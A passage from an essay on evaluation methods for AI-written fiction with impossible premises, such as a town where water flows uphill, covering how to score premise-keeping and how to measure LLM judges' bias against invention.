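If both measures are percentages, a model with 90% accuracy and a content effect of 10 gets a combined score of 26.5. A model that guessed at random, with 50% accuracy and no content effect, would get 50. The combined score ranks the random guesser higher, although the separate figures clearly show that the first model is better at logic.

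### Scoring the writer

Before anyone reads an answer, the testers should write down what the request allows. For the uphill town, the water must really flow uphill. Without the word "really", answer B, where the slope is an optical illusion, might pass. The story may include invented people, places and anything that follows from the uphill flow, but the answer may not tell the user anything false about the real world.

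Without such notes, a grader may apply rules meant for another task. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) includes a hallucination rubric under which a good answer should "Not add speculative or imagined details" and a short factual answer should beat a longer one with unsupported claims. These rules are sensible for summarising a document, but a grader applying them to answer A would count the summit lake and the flood walls as faults.

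Each model should then respond to several prompts:

- "Write a story set in a hill town" leaves the choice open, so it measures what the model tends to do.
- "Write a story set in a hill town where water flows uphill" demands a departure, so it measures whether the model can make one.
- "Explain how rainwater drains from a hill town" asks for facts, so it measures whether the model invents things when it shouldn't.

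AlienBench compared the first two kinds of prompt but had no factual one.

Suppose a model includes something impossible in 5 of 100 stories under the open prompt and keeps the premise in 95 of 100 under the demanding one. It tends toward realism but departs from it when asked. If it kept the premise in only 50, its preference for the plausible might be overriding the request, or it might just be losing track of the premise. A fourth prompt could distinguish these explanations by using a premise that is unusual but possible, such as a town where every stream runs through glass pipes. If the model drops the pipes as often as the uphill flow, it has a general problem keeping track of premises.

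The prompts should also include situations where the model could break the premise. A story that hardly mentions water will keep the premise by default, so the testers could ask for a scene in which a child drops a toy boat in the river. If every story has to include three such scenes, the testers can count errors per scene, and a long story won't look worse just for being long.

The testers can then give each answer three scores. The first two run from 0 to 2, and the third is a count of false claims about the real world that the request didn't allow.

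| Answer | Premise kept | Consequences worked out | Unlicensed claims about the real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rain runs up to a summit lake, and the rich pay for flood walls | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B: the slope turns out to be an illusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: the streams climb, but a toy boat floats down to the sea | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D: the same story as A, plus a note saying that the town exists and where | 2 | 2 | 2 |

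A and B have the same accuracy score, and A and D have the same invention scores. C scores zero for consequences because the boat was the only detail in C that could have shown an effect of the premise, and it went the wrong way.

The middle column would also identify a story that mentions the uphill streams once and then turns into an ordinary romance. That story would score 2, 0 and 0. If the testers subtracted the number of false claims from the sum of the other two scores, the romance and answer D would both total 2, although the romance needs more imagination and answer D needs its note removed.

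Adding scores can also go wrong because, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns, a simple sum treats criteria as independent when some depend on others. Suppose the people in answer B build flood walls before the surveyor arrives. The walls look like a consequence of water flowing uphill, but no water flows uphill in that answer. Whiteboard's gate deals with a similar problem by multiplication. Here it is enough to give 0 for consequences to any answer that scores 0 for the premise.

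A judge should also score each criterion in a separate request. Otherwise a good impression of one quality may raise the scores for others, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used separate requests in its main tests for this reason. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, the strength of the halo varied from 0.15 to 0.49 between judges. But this measure can change with the set of raters analysed. The same human raters had a halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when the researchers analysed them alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 when analysed together with the judges.

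A single overall mark won't reliably summarise the three scores either. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges' own scores on separate criteria could explain 74% of the variation in overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, but only 10% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Most of the variation in the DeepSeek model's verdicts must have come from something outside the rubric, or from chance.

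### Scoring the grader

A test of graders can vary two things: whether the prompt asks for fact or fiction, and whether the answer is plausible.

Suppose the testers have two short passages about rain in a hill town. In one, the water runs down to a pond in the valley, and in the other it runs up to a lake on the summit. The factual prompt asks what happens to rain in a hill town. The fiction prompt asks for a passage from a fantasy novel about rain in a hill town, which allows uphill water but doesn't require it. Human readers have rated the two passages as equally good answers to the fiction prompt.

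The grader scores both passages under both prompts, from 0 to 10. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Prompt | Plausible passage | Implausible passage | Penalty for implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Fiction | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The grader is right to penalise the implausible passage under the factual prompt, because rain doesn't run uphill. Under the fiction prompt, the passages are equally good, so the penalty should be 0, and the remaining 1 point is the bias the test is meant to measure.

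The difference between the penalties, which is 4, shows only that the grader penalises invention less when the prompt allows it. A grader with penalties of 4 and 0 would have the same difference and no bias. A grader with penalties of 9 and 5 would also have the same difference, but its bias would be 5 points, so it would penalise a good fantasy passage as heavily as the grader in the table penalises a factual error.

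The test can also use a fiction prompt that demands uphill water. The downhill passage now fails the request, so the two passages are no longer equally good, and the right penalty is no longer 0. The testers can handle this by comparing the grader with human readers:

bias = grader's penalty − human readers' penalty

Suppose readers give the downhill passage 3 and the uphill one 8, a penalty of −5. The grader gives them 7 and 8, a penalty of −1. Its bias is −1 − (−5), or 4 points. The grader still prefers the inventive passage and scores it as readers do, so the bias comes entirely from overrating the passage that ignored the request. Some judges in the false-key experiments made the same kind of error when they passed true sentences that contradicted the key.

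### Making fair pairs

The result depends on the two passages being equally good. The simplest way to get such a pair is to write one passage and change only the direction of the water, which keeps the style and length nearly the same. Edited text often reads slightly worse than the original, so half the pairs should start from the uphill version and half from the downhill one. Any damage from editing then affects both versions equally.

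People still need to check the pairs. When Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make stories less predictable without making them worse, several were broken. They caught this because they had set their standards in advance. They scored the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing which ones were meant to be less predictable. Every less predictable story had to score at least 3, and the median had to be at least 4. They also rejected pairs in which one story was more than 1.25 times as long as the other. A similar procedure would suit passages about water flowing uphill.

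The two passages should also be about equally probable under a base model, so that the test can separate a realism bias from a typicality bias. This will be difficult because "down to the sea" is a common phrase, but unusual wording in the downhill passage could make up for it.

A single pair is weak evidence of bias because the penalty can vary from pair to pair. If its standard deviation is 2 points, 100 independent pairs give a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way, enough to detect a bias of 1 point. Measuring a bias to within 0.1 points would take about 1,500 pairs. Pairs written for the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so the testers need many prompts as well as many pairs.

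They should also run the grader twice on the same material. Kochelka and colleagues did this before testing whether telling a judge which texts come from false data changes its scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 11.1% of its scores on a repeat and 23.5% when told. Kimi K3 changed 8.9% on a repeat and 11.1% when told, so most of the changes it made when told could have been due to chance.

Finally, some pairs should differ in a way that doesn't matter. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) used a similar control, checking whether a link between two judgments also appeared with the unrelated task of sorting harmful content from harmless. For the uphill town, the testers could change the river's name. If this moved the scores as much as changing the river's direction did, the grader would just be unstable.

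### Length, wording and the choice of judge

Longer answers have more room for both invention and error. One remedy is to divide the score by the length, which changes the ranking in AlienBench a lot. Ministral 3 had the highest overall score, 6.55, but only 0.36 departures per 100 tokens, while GPT-6 Astra scored 4.36 overall and had 0.43 per 100 tokens. Dividing probably overcorrects, because a description can depart on at most ten features however long it is. A better remedy is to ask every model for the same length and discard answers that miss it by too much.

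The wording of the prompt also affects how models rank. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen compared model rankings under different wordings and found a median correlation of 0.75. Only two of 30 comparisons reached 0.9, the standard they had set in advance. They recommend always using their exact prompts, which makes scores comparable between models. But testers would need to find a preference for the plausible under several wordings before claiming that a model has it in general.

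The judge's instructions can matter just as much. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges. When the judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, changing the rating scale alone shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. When they marked answers right or wrong, more detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching judges could change it by 56.1 percentage points. These tests did not involve fiction, but similar changes could easily make a small penalty for invention appear or disappear.

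Changing one word in the question can reverse a judge's verdict. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, asked a judge whether solutions to practical problems were conventional, then whether they were unconventional, and about 20% of the verdicts contradicted each other. Testers can catch such inconsistencies by asking the question both ways and, when a judge compares two stories, by swapping their order.

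Test designers should also check that the judge can do the task. When asked which was more creative, some small models used as judges couldn't reliably tell a story from the same words in random order. A judge of invented worlds should pass that check and a harder one, in which the request asks for water that flows uphill and the judge has to prefer the answer that follows it.

Using several judges helps reveal the quirks of any one of them. In AlienBench, four of the ten models had a judge from their own family on the panel of three, and removing that judge didn't change any of their ranks. But judges can agree and still be wrong, because they may have learned the same habits from the same training data.

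People therefore have to check the judges on every combination of prompt and answer. In Kochelka and colleagues' study, DeepSeek's scores were within one point of the human scores for 80.9% of the texts, but they showed a penalty for counterfactual material three to four times as large as Kimi's scores did. People should also score some texts that weren't used to write the judge's instructions, because DeepSeek's agreement with people was 0.56 on the texts used to refine its prompt and only 0.35 on new ones.

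For stories, agreement can be much worse. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, had professional screenwriters choose the better continuation in each of more than 4,000 pairs. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge each pair in both orders, and it matched the screenwriters both times in only about 1,400 pairs. A reward model they trained on these and other judgments agreed with people 68% of the time.

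### Two existing rubrics

Existing tests of fiction separate some of these scores. One is CS4, the story-revision test that Glazer and colleagues used to find components that matter for creativity. In *CS4*, Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model can answer a simple request for a dragon story by copying a good one from its training data. Copying gets harder as the request becomes more specific, because fewer existing stories fit.

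They gave each model the same basic story and asked it to revise the story in about 500 words to meet 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 constraints. Starting from the same story made the results easier to compare. GPT-3.5-Turbo then scored coherence and checked whether the story met each constraint. Atmakuru and colleagues multiplied the two results to get the quality under n constraints:

QUC_n = coherence (from 0 to 1) × share of the n constraints met

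The *relative creativity score* is the drop in this quality between few constraints and many. A smaller drop is supposed to mean a more creative model. Suppose a model has a coherence of 0.8 and meets 70% of 7 constraints, for a quality of 0.56. With 39 constraints, its coherence is 0.7 and it meets half of them, for a quality of 0.35 and a drop of 0.21. A much worse model that went from 0.10 to 0.05 would have a smaller drop, so the score is meaningful only alongside the quality itself.

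The separate scores are more useful for studying dropped premises. When the number of constraints rose from 7 to 23, LLaMA-2's stories stayed about as coherent but met 25% fewer constraints. Answer B fails in the same way, because it tells a coherent story but leaves out what the user asked for.

CS4 can't show whether impossible premises are harder to keep than possible ones. Atmakuru and colleagues limited half of the requests to realistic fiction because ChatGPT had tended to respond to long lists of constraints with fantasy. They thought this made any constraint easy to meet, since "anything could happen in a fantasy world". That isn't true of a fantasy world with rules. In the uphill town, for example, a toy boat can't simply float down to the sea. Researchers could adapt CS4 by writing matched lists of possible and impossible constraints, then testing whether models drop the impossible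 ones more often as the lists get longer.

Another rubric includes plausibility in the mark. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models for science-fiction stories of about 300 words. GPT-4o scored each story from 0 to 5 on scientific concepts, speculative logic, characters, world-building, and ethical and philosophical themes. The researchers averaged three rounds of scoring for each story.

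Speculative logic includes the plausibility of the invented elements "given the story's established rules". This is a good standard for almost any story. Under it, a story loses no marks for water that flows uphill, but answer C does lose marks for the boat. The score for scientific concepts, which covers how well a story introduces and explains its scientific ideas, is fair only when the request calls for science. A user who asks for hard science fiction, which tries to respect real science, may reasonably expect some explanation of why the water flows uphill, but a fairy tale doesn't need one, and an explanation might spoil it.

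A bigger problem for requests like the uphill town is that the rubric's instructions show the judge the story but not the request. Answer B could therefore get high marks for a clear scientific explanation and consistent logic, even though the user had asked for something else. Adding the request and a separate score for keeping its premise would fix this.

Keeping the five scores separate revealed a trade-off. When Li, Song and colleagues raised the temperature of a small Llama model, its scores for concepts and world-building rose, but its score for logic fell. An average would have hidden much of this. Nine students also scored some of the stories, and their average ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.61 to 0.69. But all of those stories came from one small model, and the students' average for each criterion was close to 4, so we can't tell from this agreement whether the judge scores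 stranger or much worse stories fairly.

### Vague requests and divided readers

Most requests, such as "Write a story about a town", don't say how much invention they allow. For these, a test can measure how often a model writes a realistic story or a fantasy, without scoring either higher. For less obvious cases, several people could independently write down what the request requires, allows and forbids. If they disagree, for example about whether an optical illusion is acceptable, the testers should rewrite the prompt or report its results separately.

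Giving a grader these notes might also help, but telling DeepSeek which texts came from false data made it more lenient and less accurate. The testers should therefore score the answers both with and without the notes.

Disagreement about quality is harder to remove. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how well readers agreed about the quality of writing, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.41 among readers with graduate training in writing and 0.08 among college-educated general readers. When the AI models had imitated an author from examples in the prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human versions, but the general readers preferred the AI ones.

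*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a similar division among 101 people who had rated stories. One group, mostly non-experts, cared more about readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how a story develops its themes and varies its rhetoric. Two passages that seem equally good to one group may not seem so to the other, so testers should match the passages separately for each group and report the grader's bias relative to each. Scores for keeping the premise should be less affected, because readers with different tastes can still agree on facts in the story, such as which way the water flows.

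A test of invention also risks rewarding strangeness for its own sake. One common measure of originality counts word sequences that don't appear in existing text. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared this measure with 8,618 judgments from expert writers. The writers considered about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for novelty not creative, although more novel expressions did tend to be more creative.

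A test can require a story to be both original and logical, but how well this works depends on the judge. Lu and colleagues had a judge rate 150 plots by people and 150 by language models, and counted a plot as creative if it scored at least 4 out of 5 on both qualities. Only three plots passed, all of them by people. The researchers had labelled every human plot creative and every AI plot uncreative, so the test's accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing. Those labels are crude, since people write dull plots too, and a lower pass mark might have worked better. On average, the judge scored the human plots higher, at 2.69 compared with 2.02.

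The three scores for the uphill town avoid the problem because none of them rewards distance from the real world. Giving the townspeople nine legs would earn nothing, because extra legs don't follow from the water. A model could list dozens of trivial consequences to raise its score, but the score stops at 2. An answer should get a 2 only if the consequences affect what people in the story do, as when the rich in answer A pay for flood walls.
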